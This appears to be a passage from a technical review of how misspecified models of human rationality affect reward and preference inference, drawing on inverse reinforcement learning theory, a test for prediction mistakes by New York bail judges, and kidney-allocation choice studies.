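Evidence about a person's internal reasoning could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who calls instead of folding. She may want to win money and judge from the cards that her opponent, Bob, probably has a weaker hand. Or she may want Bob to win, to flatter him, and judge from his confidence that his hand is stronger. These opposite motives lead to the same action. If she were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from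 Bob's manner. For a human player, we would first have to know what the activity in her brain represents. We could also watch her play when she knows Bob's hand, but interpreting that would require normative assumptions.

### Errors in the model that do no harm

In practice, designers commit to a rationality model, usually Boltzmann choice, knowing that it is at least slightly wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) works out exactly which errors in the model are harmless when the system has unlimited data. Under the weaker of its two standards, an error is harmless if the inferred reward function has the same best policies as the true one. The stronger standard requires both functions to rank all policies in the same order.

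The Boltzmann model meets the weaker standard if, in every situation, the person takes the best actions most often and every other action at least occasionally. Beyond that, how often they make each mistake doesn't matter. They can be careful with money and careless about food, or make some mistakes far more often than the formula predicts. The condition excludes any bias strong enough to make a worse action the most common one, such as the procrastinating writer's bias toward delay on each day before the deadline.

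The stronger standard, ranking all policies correctly, is much harder to meet. The person must really be Boltzmann-rational, and the model can be wrong about nothing except β, which Skalse and Abate call a temperature parameter. An error of any size in β leaves the ranking unchanged, because it only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number. But β has to be the same in every situation, so the person who is careful only with money no longer qualifies.

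A wrong β is harmless only if the system can compensate by rescaling the rewards, which explains the apparent conflict between this guarantee and Ghosal and colleagues' finding that overestimating β is harmful. Bobu and colleagues' robot couldn't rescale its rewards because its squared weights had to add up to 1. When the scale is fixed and β is wrong, no available reward function fits the behavior exactly, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

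A model that assumes people never err tolerates no misspecification by either standard. Boltzmann choice is the better default.

### Errors that void the guarantee

The system also needs a discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay, and a model of the environment, which gives the probability of each outcome of an action. Skalse and Abate's 2023 paper showed that both must be exactly right to guarantee even the correct best policies. They presumed that nearly correct inputs would give a nearly correct result, but left the question for later work.

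Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, found that a small error in the assumed discount rate or model of the environment can lead to a large error in the inferred reward function. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0 means that both rank all policies identically and 1 means that they are opposites. If either assumption is wrong at all, the system can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions, which they describe as very large. These results cover Boltzmann choice, perfect choice and almost any other model that discounts in the standard way.

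A tiny error in the assumed discount rate can cause a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a system assumes that a person values each day at 99% of the day before, when the true figure is 98%. Take any reward function that fits the person's behavior, then add 990 whenever a day ends at home and subtract 1,000 whenever a day starts there. At 99%, tomorrow morning's loss of 1,000 is worth 990 tonight, so it cancels the gain. The changed function therefore predicts the same behavior, and no amount of data will make the system reject it. At 98%, the loss is worth only 980 tonight, which leaves 10 units of false reward for every night at home. If both amounts are a hundred times larger, the false reward is 1,000 a night.

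A wrong model of the environment can cause a similar problem. If a system models a train as late half the time, it can add 1,000 to the reward for being late and subtract 1,000 from the reward for being on time without changing its predictions. If the train is actually late 51% of the time, these changes add a false 20 to the expected reward for taking it.

These are worst cases. A real system is unlikely to choose a reward function with huge rewards and penalties that cancel out, especially if its designers told it to prefer small weights or a few simple features. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the set of reward functions could avoid some of these failures, but they point out that the set must still contain the true one. A short list of features protects against strange reward functions, but it can also leave a robot without a feature for keeping coffee away from someone's clothes.

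A third result concerns small errors of any kind in predicted behavior. Under Boltzmann choice, someone who slightly prefers one of two meals might pick it 50.5% of the time, and someone with the opposite preference 49.5% of the time. They behave almost identically, but their reward functions are as far apart as possible. Skalse and Abate prove that every rationality model in which behavior changes smoothly with reward has this weakness. Confusing the two preferences is unimportant if β is high, because the person then hardly cares which meal they get. But the choices don't reveal β, so the person may instead care a lot and choose erratically.

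### When better models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reached a more optimistic conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They measured the error in the human model by its KL divergence (how badly the model's probabilities predict what people do) and the error in the reward by the squared distance between the true and inferred weights.

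Hong and colleagues begin with a negative result for actions that vary continuously, like the force of a push. For any model and any set of observations, there could be a person whose behavior the model predicts almost perfectly but whose reward function it gets badly wrong. The squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest value possible. This person behaves as the model predicts, except that they strongly favor a tiny range of actions around each observed one. These ranges are so narrow that they barely affect the divergence between the person's behavior and the model's predictions, but every observation falls inside one. Hong and colleagues consider this case too contrived to be likely in practice.

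Their positive result needs a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a weight has made an action less likely, raising it further can't make the action more likely again. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla won't switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Under this condition,

average squared error in the weights ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

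where c measures how strongly the condition holds. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves this limit. Better human models then reliably lead to better rewards. The condition can fail in simple cases, though. Hong and colleagues describe a grid where going up is best when a certain weight is low or high, but not when it is in between.

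Hong and colleagues also show that the divergence grows at most in proportion to an error in the discount rate, whereas Skalse and Abate found that an arbitrarily small error can ruin the result. The findings differ because Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one set of weights fits the data best, which rules out the payments and charges that cancel. Skalse and Abate object that this assumption fails in most real cases, and that similar weights don't ensure similar rankings of policies.

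The limit can also be too loose to be useful. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, an assumed discount rate of 0.98 and a true one of 0.97, it only guarantees a divergence below about 167. Even a model that gave a person's actual choices a one-in-a-million chance would have a divergence of about 14.

The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In one set, simulated people crossed a grid where they could take a nearby reward or risk passing lava to reach a better one. Some underestimated how often they would slip, and others were short-sighted. In every case, the error in the inferred reward rose gradually with the error in the model.

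Hong and colleagues also had 10 people play a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad, and the system had to infer where the pad was. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the researchers gradually replaced the system's model of a near-perfect pilot with a model of these players, the inferred position of the pad became steadily more accurate. But in each experiment the system inferred only one number, so it had no second feature to which it could misattribute anything.

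### People who are still learning

All of these results assume that people's behavior follows a fixed rule. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, from May 2026, drops this assumption. Its example is a viewer who tries many genres before discovering that they enjoy thrillers most. A recommendation system that treats the early choices as preferences will learn the wrong tastes.

One set of results covers any learner whose average loss from choosing worse options shrinks to zero over time. A system can learn what such a learner likes best by assuming that their latest choice is their favorite, and its total loss exceeds the learner's by at most a small constant. It can't learn the rest of the reward function, because different reward functions can produce the same choices. For example, someone who chooses thrillers every evening may care only about thrillers or may like every genre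 equally.

The paper obtains a stronger result for people who choose by applying the Boltzmann formula to reward estimates that become accurate with experience. The system counts how often the person picks each option and inverts the formula to infer the rewards. If the person learns quickly enough, later choices outweigh the early mistakes and the system's average error shrinks toward zero.

This suggests a way to tell inexperience from an unmodeled value. Mistakes due to inexperience should become rarer as the person learns, but choices based on a lasting value should not. This method wouldn't separate values from lasting biases, and the paper doesn't test it. The paper's guarantee also applies only once the person has tried every option at least once, and it is weak while some options have rarely been tried. A person who never eats a forbidden ingredient will never meet that requirement.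 The Boltzmann formula can represent such an absolute refusal only as an infinite difference in reward.

### Which results cover a missing value

A value can be missing in two ways. The robot arm recorded its own position but had no feature for distance from the person, so its set of reward functions was too small. In the original meal example, the system didn't record the ingredient, so no reward function defined on its data could include the rule.

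| Result | What the model may get wrong | Does it cover a missing value? |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and Mindermann | Anything about the planner | No. Every reward function is available, and behavior still can't single one out |
| Skalse and Abate, 2023 and 2024 | The form of choice, β, the discount rate or the environment | No. The true reward function must be in the set |
| Hong and colleagues | How people depart from the assumed model | No. The true weights must be in the set |
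| *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* | What people believe while they are still learning | No. The reward function may depend on anything recorded, but on nothing else |

We can still apply some of these theorems to a missing value by treating Y as part of the planner, as in the meal example. The person is then modeled as valuing only X and erring in an unusual way, and the theorems show when a system will at least get X right. By Skalse and Abate's stronger standard, the system is guaranteed to get X right only if leaving out Y has exactly the same effect as changing β. This is pure absorption, as with the commuters whose dislike of crowding was unrelated to travel time and price. When slower trains were also more crowded, leaving out crowding did more than lower β, so the guarantee wouldn't apply.

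Where its conditions hold, Hong and colleagues' limit also implies that omitting a value does little to distort the other weights if that value rarely changes what the person does. But the divergence depends on how often a value affects behavior and has little to do with how much the person cares about it. If someone comes across a forbidden ingredient once a year, leaving the prohibition out of the model will hardly affect the estimated weights on taste and price, yet an assistant that relies on those weights will still serve them the forbidden meal that day.

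## Bail judges: separating mistakes from unmeasured aims

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem leaves little hope of identifying people's errors from their choices alone, but some records also show how the choices turned out. In New York City, judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, and they are supposed to consider only how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. If a judge releases a defendant, the records show whether that person returned to court. Economists have used these records to argue that some judges' decisions are mistakes rather than the result of unusual values.

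### Omitted payoff bias

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues compared New York judges with an algorithm that predicted what defendants would do if released. The judges released some defendants the algorithm rated as risky and detained others it rated as safe. In one simulation, following the algorithm would have reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime.

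The judges may have misjudged the risks, noticed something in the courtroom that the file omits, or cared about something other than the outcome the algorithm predicts. Kleinberg and colleagues call the last problem omitted payoff bias. Suppose a judge releases a man who is fairly likely to miss court, because he would lose his job if jailed. A comparison based only on missed court dates will count the release as a mistake and make the judge look worse than the algorithm, even if the judge predicted the risk perfectly.

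Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether other aims could explain the gap by looking at outcomes that judges might care about separately, such as violent crime and racial inequity. The algorithm could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while also reducing racial disparities. A judge who cared mainly about violent crime would therefore also have done better by following the algorithm. This is good evidence that the aims they measured don't explain the gap, but it doesn't rule out an unmeasured aim, such as protecting people's jobs.

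### What an uncertain decision reveals

Judges can't be sure which defendants will return to court, and this uncertainty can make the judges' preferences easier to infer. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies the general problem, called inverse decision theory. An observer watches someone make yes-or-no decisions under uncertainty and tries to infer how bad that person thinks each kind of mistake is.

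Their main example is an emergency doctor who decides whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having one, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q) · c and not treating has an expected loss of q · (1 − c), so treating is better whenever q is greater than c. A doctor who treats patients at 25% risk but not at 15% must therefore have a c between 0.15 and 0.25.

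If every case were clear, all doctors would make the same decisions and c could be anything between 0 and 1. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can then estimate it with any useful precision, however many decisions it has. When cases are uncertain, an observer can get within ε of the true c, with probability at least 1 − δ, after

ln(2/δ) / (p · ε)

decisions, where p measures how common cases near the doctor's threshold are. If all levels of risk are equally common, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to get within 0.05 with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes 738.

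Unlike a Boltzmann chooser, this doctor never chooses at random, so the observer learns how strong the doctor's preferences are from the odds at which the decision changes.

The method can also handle some consistent errors. Suppose the doctor ignores every test result except blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can recalculate each patient's risk from those two measurements and find the threshold as before. An observer who doesn't know which results the doctor ignores can still find c under some further conditions, but may need many more decisions. Assuming only that the doctor does almost as well as possible isn't enough to find c, even with unlimited data.

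Laidlaw and Russell assume that the observer knows how likely each patient is to be having a heart attack and that the doctor has no information beyond what the observer sees. Neither assumption holds for bail. Nobody learns whether detained defendants would have come to court, and judges talk to defendants whom researchers never meet.

### Testing for mistakes

*Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (Rambachan, 2022) develops a test that allows for both problems. It again assumes that the judge releases a defendant if the chance of a missed court date is below some threshold t. The threshold depends on how the judge weighs the two possible mistakes. If the judge considers detaining someone who would have come back half as bad as releasing someone who doesn't, t is one third. The researcher doesn't know t, so they look for decisions that no value of t could explain.

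The test has four steps:

1. Sort the defendants into groups by their recorded characteristics, such as age, charge and criminal record. For each group, calculate how many the judge released and how many of those missed court.
2. Work out the highest possible share of the detained defendants in each group who would have missed court, using the decisions of other judges.
3. Choose which characteristics may affect the judge's preferences. The others may affect only the judge's beliefs about risk. Economists call this an exclusion restriction.
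4. Among defendants who are alike in the characteristics that may affect preferences, compare the released defendants in each group with the detained defendants in every other group.

Suppose a judge hears 100 cases from each of two groups. All the defendants are the same race and age, but those in the high-risk group have missed court before.

| | Low-risk group | High-risk group |
|---|---|---|
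| Released | 80 | 50 |
| Released and missed court | 4 (5%) | 20 (40%) |
| Detained | 20 | 50 |
| Detained and would have missed court | At most 6 (30%) | Unknown |

The figure of 6 comes from comparing this judge with more lenient ones. Suppose the lenient judges released 95 of every 100 low-risk defendants, and 5 of those missed court. Even if all 5 they detained would also have missed court, the total would be at most 10 in 100. If the court assigns cases to judges at random, that limit also applies to this judge's low-risk defendants. Since 4 of those this judge released missed court, at most 6 of the 20 detained would have.

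The judge released only people whose risk seemed to be below the threshold t. If the judge's predictions are right on average, no more than a share t of those released will miss court, so the 40% in the high-risk group means t is at least 40%. The judge detained only people whose risk seemed to be above t, so the 30% in the low-risk group means t is at most 30%, and no threshold meets both conditions.

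Information that isn't in the file could explain why the judge released one high-risk defendant and not another, but it doesn't excuse the judge. The 40% rate of missed court dates among the high-risk defendants released already reflects how well the judge chose them. The judge could have released the 20 low-risk detainees and detained a random 20 of the released high-risk defendants instead. On average, this would have prevented 8 missed court dates and caused at most 6, with the same number of people in jail.

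If the limit for the low-risk detainees had been 50% instead of 30%, any t from 40% to 50% would have explained these decisions. The researcher would then have learned roughly how the judge weighs the two mistakes, much as in Laidlaw and Russell's method, and would have found no evidence of error.

### Why no test exists without the restriction

Rambachan proves that without the exclusion restriction, the test can't find mistakes if the judge might have useful private information. Suppose the judge's preferences can depend on whether a defendant has missed court before. Every decision in the table would then make sense if the judge had a threshold of 45% for people who have and 25% for people who haven't. Tolerating more risk from people with worse records would be odd, but the decisions can't rule it out. The general problem is unsolvable for the same reason, because the same behavior can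 be attributed to either values or errors.

The restriction isn't enough on its own either. Without the comparison with lenient judges, we can't rule out that all 20 low-risk detainees were certain to miss court and that the judge somehow knew it. Any threshold of at least 40% would then explain the decisions.

Rambachan suggests that researchers can justify a restriction by following earlier studies, appealing to laws or social norms about what judges should consider, or trying several restrictions to see whether the result changes. One earlier study, *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions* (Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, 2021), found evidence of racial bias in New York bail decisions, which is a good reason to let race affect preferences in the test. This keeps the test from counting prejudice as a mistake in prediction, though it doesn't excuse the bias.

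An appeal to the law is a normative assumption, so a judge who fails the test either predicted badly or acted on a preference that the law doesn't allow. The difference may not matter much to someone deciding whether to trust the judge's decisions, but it matters a great deal to someone trying to learn what the judge values.

The restriction also covers facts that aren't in the records. In *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, a report for the University of Chicago Crime Lab, Rambachan and Ludwig (2024) point out that a judge may learn about a defendant's family in the courtroom and be more reluctant to detain some people because of it. Suppose the judge in the table accepts a 45% risk from single parents of small children and a 25% risk from everyone else. If all 50 released high-risk defendants are such parents and none of the 20 low-risk detainees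 are, the judge has made no mistake but still fails the test.

Rambachan and Ludwig say that this would threaten their conclusions if the same circumstances made a defendant more likely to miss court and the judge more reluctant to detain them. But the problem could arise even if being a single parent had no effect on risk, because the judge would still release some parents who were riskier than the childless people in jail. They therefore describe their results as a joint test of whether judges predict accurately and whether judges' preferences satisfy the restriction.

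### What the New York records show

Rambachan applied the test to arrests from November 2008 to November 2013. The sample had 569,256 cases and 265 judges, but the test covered only the 25 busiest judges, who each heard at least 5,000 cases. They released 74% of defendants, and about 15% of those missed court.

There were only about four cases for each combination of recorded characteristics. Rambachan therefore trained an algorithm on defendants released by other judges and used its predictions to sort the 25 judges' cases into ten levels of risk. The test compared released defendants from the upper five levels with detained defendants from the lower five. The algorithm was only moderately accurate, but this doesn't bias the test against the judges, because the algorithm only sorts the cases and the test uses what the defendants actually did. Poor sorting would make the groups more alike,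 so the test would detect fewer mistakes.

| Characteristics that may affect preferences | Judges who fail, each tested at the 5% level | Judges who fail after correction for testing 25 judges |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race and age | 12 (48%) | 5 (20%) |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 (56%) | 8 (32%) |

The correction is needed because about one judge in 25 would fail by chance even if none made mistakes. With it, we can be 95% confident that at least as many judges as the last column shows violate the test's assumptions. Rambachan concludes from this that at least 20% of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, and the same conclusion appears in the version published in 2024. The figure describes only the 25 busiest judges, and the other 240 may be better or worse. It is also a minimum, since a judge can make many mistakes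 without failing the test.

The last row looks strange because allowing more kinds of preference should not make decisions harder to explain. If no preference based on race and charge can explain a judge's decisions, no preference based on race alone can either. The likely reason is that Rambachan predicted risk separately for felony and lesser charges in that version, which revealed mistakes that had averaged out within the old groups.

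None of the four versions lets preferences depend on sex. Women made up about 20% of the defendants these judges released and 11% of those they detained. This could be because women were less likely to miss court. But if some judges were simply more reluctant to jail women, the test could be counting some of that leniency as error.

The random assignment of cases is also slightly in doubt. Judges work shifts on a rotating calendar, so their assignment to defendants should be close to random within the same courtroom and period. Rambachan checked whether lenient and strict judges had similar defendants and found only small differences. The check passed for the whole sample and for every subgroup except young Black defendants. This exception deserves some attention because the largest violations involved Black defendants for 9 of the 12 judges who failed when preferences could depend on race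 and age, and for 13 of the 14 who failed when they could depend on race and charge.

However, the result doesn't depend entirely on random assignment. In another version, Rambachan and Ludwig instead assumed a limit on how much riskier detained defendants were than released ones. A large share of judges still failed under a range of limits.

### What kind of mistake

For every judge who failed at the 5% level in the two most flexible versions of the test, the largest violation involved defendants in the top two or bottom two levels of predicted risk. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the middle levels, every judge passed.

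This pattern suggests that judges underreact to the information in the file. Suppose one group of defendants has an 80% chance of missing court and another has a 20% chance. The odds are 4 to 1 in the first group and 1 to 4 in the second, so they differ by a factor of 16. If a judge thinks the chances are 67% and 33%, the odds differ by only a factor of 4. This judge will release too many people from the first group and detain too many from the second. Rambachan estimated this kind of error by comparing the highest and lowest levels of risk. Wherever the estimates were precise enough to show a direction, the judges had underreacted.

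Either these judges mispredict risk, or they predict it perfectly but tolerate more risk from riskier people. Both explanations fit the decisions equally well, and only the exclusion restriction separates them. The second, which treats the apparent mistakes as values, isn't very believable, because the judges would have to be strict with people who have good records and lenient with people who have bad ones, even among defendants of the same race and age. The test already allows for more ordinary values, such as sparing the young or being harsh on people charged with felonies, and at least a fifth of the judges still failed it.

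A more serious alternative is that judges act on an unrecorded value, such as concern for single parents. To explain the results, this value would have to lead judges to release many people from the riskiest groups but few enough from the safest groups to leave a violation. That is possible, and researchers could check it by recording family circumstances. Until somebody finds such a value, underreaction is the better explanation, especially since people are known to reason badly about probabilities.

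### How much the choice of outcome matters

The Crime Lab report also varies the outcome that judges are supposed to be predicting. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted new arrests as well as missed court dates, the share of judges who failed rose to at least 64%. But New York asked judges to consider only missed court dates, so a judge who followed this instruction could look mistaken when researchers added arrests. That would be omitted payoff bias in reverse, with the researchers measuring an aim the judge doesn't have. When Rambachan and Ludwig treated missed court dates, arrests for violent crimes and other arrests as three separate outcomes, the share was again at least 20%.

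Among the judges who failed at the 5% level, the median judge made systematic mistakes in an estimated minimum of 31% of cases if race and age could affect preferences, and 24% if race and charge could. For individual judges, the minimum ranged from 6% to 46%. For the median judge, the harm from these mistakes was equivalent to a difference of 10 to 12 percentage points in the share of released defendants who missed court.

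All these cases predate 2019, when New York substantially changed the conditions under which judges can set bail. Rambachan and Ludwig leave open whether judges still make the same mistakes.

### When to overrule the judge

Knowing where judges make mistakes can help decide when to use an algorithm instead. Rambachan simulated two ways of replacing the judges who failed the test with an algorithm. One replaced them in every case, and the other only for defendants in the two highest and two lowest risk levels. Because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released, he compared the worst results consistent with the data.

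Replacing the judges only at the highest and lowest levels of risk never made the results worse, however bad a needless detention was compared with a missed court date, and sometimes improved them by up to 20%. Replacing them in every case brought no improvement or did harm if a needless detention was between 0.3 and 0.8 times as bad as a missed court date, and at some ratios the results were up to 25% worse. For defendants at the middle levels of risk, the judges may have known useful things that weren't in the file.

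Replacing judges who had passed the test could also make decisions worse, because an algorithm that treated every disagreement with a judge as the judge's error would lose whatever those judges had learned in the courtroom.

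## Kidney allocation: what people say they were weighing

Researchers who want a kidney allocation algorithm to reflect people's moral views have mostly had to rely on choices alone. No later event shows whether the right patient received a kidney, whereas bail records at least show whether a released defendant came back to court. The researchers ask people which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, then fit a Boltzmann model to the answers. Some have also repeated the questions or asked people to explain their answers, which helps show what the error term contains.

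The usual model adds up a patient's features, each multiplied by a fixed weight. According to *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026), the United States already ranks lung patients this way and is considering doing the same for heart patients.

### Scores for eight patients

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) studies kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors trade donors. Several sets of trades may allow the same number of transplants, and the researchers wanted to use people's moral judgments to break such ties. They first asked 100 people which attributes should count. Another 289 people then each compared eight imaginary patients in all 28 possible pairs. The patients were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily,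 and had either skin cancer in remission or no other major health problem.

The researchers fitted a Bradley–Terry model and gave each patient a score equal to exp(β · r), so the chance of choosing one patient over another is the first patient's score divided by the sum of the two scores. The young, healthy patient who rarely drank got a score of 1, and the same patient with cancer in remission got 0.236, so the model predicts that people will choose the first over the second 81% of the time. Freedman and colleagues warn that these scores don't mean saving the first patient is four times as important. The gap between the scores depends on how rarely people choose the second patient, and because the researchers pooled everyone's answers, it reflects both disagreement between people and inconsistency within each person.

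In the simulations, the algorithm matched the highest-scoring patients nearly twice as often as the lowest-scoring ones. Replacing the scores with almost equal numbers that preserved the ranking made very little difference, so an error in β would have done little harm.

These scores also made no assumption about how the attributes combine, because each of the eight patients had a separate score. Scoring every patient separately becomes impractical with more detailed descriptions, since five features with four to six values each already give more than 2,000 possible patients. Later studies therefore usually give each feature a single weight, which makes a second child count exactly as much as the first.

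### The same question many times

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) measured how consistent people's judgments are. In the larger of their two studies, they analyzed the answers of 52 people who judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs came back twice in every session, with the patients and features in a different order to make them harder to recognize. People gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on three easy pairs, and 86% to 88% of the time on three hard ones. Only 5 of the 52 never changed an answer.

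*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found similar results with 404 people over three to five sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated cases 6% to 20% of the time, and did so more often when the case involved more tradeoffs.

Some of this fits the Boltzmann model well. In the 2024 study, people were less consistent on the hard pairs when their fitted scores for the two patients were close. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause, since people took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. On one hard pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds for these answers and 9.1 for their usual one. People also saw a window for confirming each choice, and they went back to change it in fewer than 2% of trials, although this would catch only slips they noticed immediately.

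Fitted models can make people look less consistent than they are. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. The predictions of two linear models of the same person differed on about 17% of pairs. The researchers then simulated a perfectly consistent person who always prefers the patient with the longer wait, breaks ties by number of dependents, and breaks any remaining ties by other features in a fixed order. Predictions from models of this simulated person still differed on about 11% of pairs. A linear model can represent such a rule if its weights fall steeply enough, so the predictions probably differed because 60 answers are too few to estimate the weights precisely.

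### Twenty explanations

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public. They asked participants to imagine helping a hospital committee write its rules for allocating kidneys. Participants discussed which features should count and then explained their choices in three comparisons. Two of the comparisons came from a study by Boerstler and colleagues, in which many people had changed their answers to them.

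Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules. One considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many, saying that "the suffering is enormous in both situations", whether a parent's death leaves one child or two. Several counted time on the waiting list only once it reached five to ten years, because the interviewers had told them this is the average life expectancy on dialysis. Another compared the years of life each patient would gain, and considered dependents only if the gains were close. Some participants also made the importance of one feature depend on another, for instance by counting children only if the patient was young.

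Four participants changed their views during the interview. One had said that a patient's working hours after the transplant shouldn't matter, but later used them as a sign of quality of life. Six participants were unsure of their judgments, and some said that more information about the patients might change their decision.

### How a fixed rule comes to look like noise

A simple example shows what a linear model does with the yes-or-no rule. In every comparison, one patient has more children and the other would gain ten more years of life. If only one patient has children, the person deciding always chooses that patient. If both have children, the person always chooses the one who would gain more years. The model's inputs include each patient's number of children and the years each would gain, so no feature is missing. The table shows six equally common comparisons and the best-fitting linear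 model's probability for each choice.

| Children of the two patients | The person chooses | Probability under the linear model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | The parent | 29% |
| 2 and 0 | The parent | 63% |
| 3 and 0 | The parent | 87% |
| 2 and 1 | The patient who gains more years | 71% |
| 3 and 1 | The patient who gains more years | 37% |
| 3 and 2 | The patient who gains more years | 71% |

The model treats the choices in the first and fifth rows as probable mistakes, and gives the person's choices an average probability of only 60%. It can't do better because its predictions depend only on the differences between the two patients. In both the first and fourth rows, one patient has one more child and the other gains ten more years, so the model must make the same prediction for both rows, but the person makes opposite choices.

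If we set the value of ten extra years at 1 unit, the fitted β is 2.3 and each child is worth 0.61 units. If the analyst replaces the number of children with a variable that is 1 for parents and 0 for everyone else, the same formula fits all six choices perfectly, and β rises without limit. The first model absorbed part of the person's rule as noise and misattributed part of it to the number of children, which the person doesn't care about. An allocation system that used the first model would pass over a parent of one for a childless patient and favor a parent of three over a parent of one, both against the person's wishes.

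Repeating the questions would expose this error. The linear model predicts that this person, shown the first comparison ten times, would choose the childless patient about seven times, but they would choose the parent all ten times. A poor fit despite consistent answers to identical questions suggests that the model has the wrong form or lacks a feature.

### Four things in one number

The interviews and repeated surveys point to four different reasons why a person's choices may depart from a linear model:

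| Reason | Example | Likely answers to a repeated question |
|---|---|---|
| A stable rule the model can't represent | Treating dependents as yes or no | The same every time |
| A change of mind | Deciding that working hours matter after all | One answer before the change, another after it |
| Real uncertainty | Finding two patients equally deserving | Either answer, mostly in close cases |
| A slip | Clicking on the wrong patient | An occasional departure from the usual answer |

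If an analyst fits one linear model to all of a person's answers, all four tend to lower β. Only slips are clearly errors that an assistant should correct.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, offer a test for what belongs in that last row. They count a moral judgment as distorted if it comes from ignorance, forgetfulness, inattention, confusion, excessive emotion or bias. They argue that this doesn't impose an outside standard, since most people accept that such influences distort judgment and criticize others for them. One of their examples is a surgeon who had to choose a kidney recipient within minutes of a 3 a.m. phone call. The surgeon would probably agree that a rested judgment deserves more weight. Treating these influences as distortions is a normative assumption, but a fairly modest one.

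*Indecision Modeling* (2020) points out that earlier kidney studies assumed people strictly prefer one patient. When a survey forces undecided people to choose, their answers look like errors or weak preferences. Respondents may also fill in missing facts differently each time. Someone who pictures a patient's dependents as toddlers on Monday and as teenagers on Thursday has a good reason to give different answers, but the survey records the same patient both times.

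Changes of mind are also hard to interpret. In the study of 404 people, about half relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Their earlier answers are the better guide to their values if they were getting tired, but the later ones are better if they were still working out what mattered to them. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't distinguish these explanations from choices alone, even choices collected over several sessions, and also need to ask people for their reasons.

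### Whether richer models reduce the noise

If thresholds cause much of the apparent noise, models that can represent them should predict people's choices much better. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025) built such a model in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*. It learns a separate curve for each feature, and each curve can include a sudden step and can depend on another feature's value. For simulated people who followed rules like those from the interviews, it predicted 89% of choices, compared with 85% for an ordinary linear model. On the real choices from Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, the advantage almost disappeared. Both models predicted 90% of choices in the first study, and in the second the new model predicted 90% and the linear model 89%.

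Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, found a clearer improvement. They used data from 77 people who each made about 480 kidney allocation choices, and added a squared term for every feature so that a feature's importance could grow or shrink as its value rose. This improved predictions for 56 of the 77 people and raised average accuracy from 87.8% to 89.1%.

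Their data also allow a rough estimate of how much of the noise came from the form of the model. Nearly a quarter of the comparisons repeated a question the person had already seen, and people contradicted themselves on 6.9% of these. No model of an individual could exceed 93.1% accuracy on the repeated questions. The linear model reached 89.9%, and the model with squared terms reached 92.5%. Of the linear model's 10.1% error, 6.9 points came from people's inconsistency and 3.2 from the model. The squared terms removed 2.6 of those 3.2 points. Both scores may be slightly too high, because copies of a test question could have been in the training data.

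On this evidence, the apparent noise fell by about a quarter, and most of what remained was real variation in people's answers. Nonlinear values are a smaller part of the error term, on average, than the interviews might suggest. But that average includes many easy pairs, and a threshold matters only in certain cases. Using the linear model to make group decisions for all 77 people would have lowered their total welfare by only about 1%, as measured by the richer model.

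A good fit doesn't show that the richer model has the right form either. In the worked example, suppose the ten extra years are worth 2 units, while one child is worth 3, two are worth 4 and three are worth 3. A model with a squared term can produce these values, and they predict all six choices correctly. But they imply that a third child counts against a patient, which the person doesn't believe.

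Richer models also need a lot of data. Wojtowicz and colleagues added squared terms to the linear model. In a survey about distributing donated food, with 45 choices per person, this improved predictions for only 3 of 19 people. With about 69 choices each about whom a self-driving car should spare, it improved predictions for only 1 person in 200. An analyst with a short survey therefore has a sound statistical reason to keep the linear model, even if people don't think linearly.

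### How far to trust stated reasons

People can sincerely give reasons that had nothing to do with their choice. The interviewees knew they would have to justify themselves, which may have made their reasoning sound more orderly than it was. When the interviewers showed them five descriptions of decision strategies, many chose weighting features and adding them up, although half of the participants had used rules that don't fit that strategy. They couldn't give precise weights. Many also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. With only three comparisons per person, the researchers couldn't check whether anyone followed their stated rule consistently.

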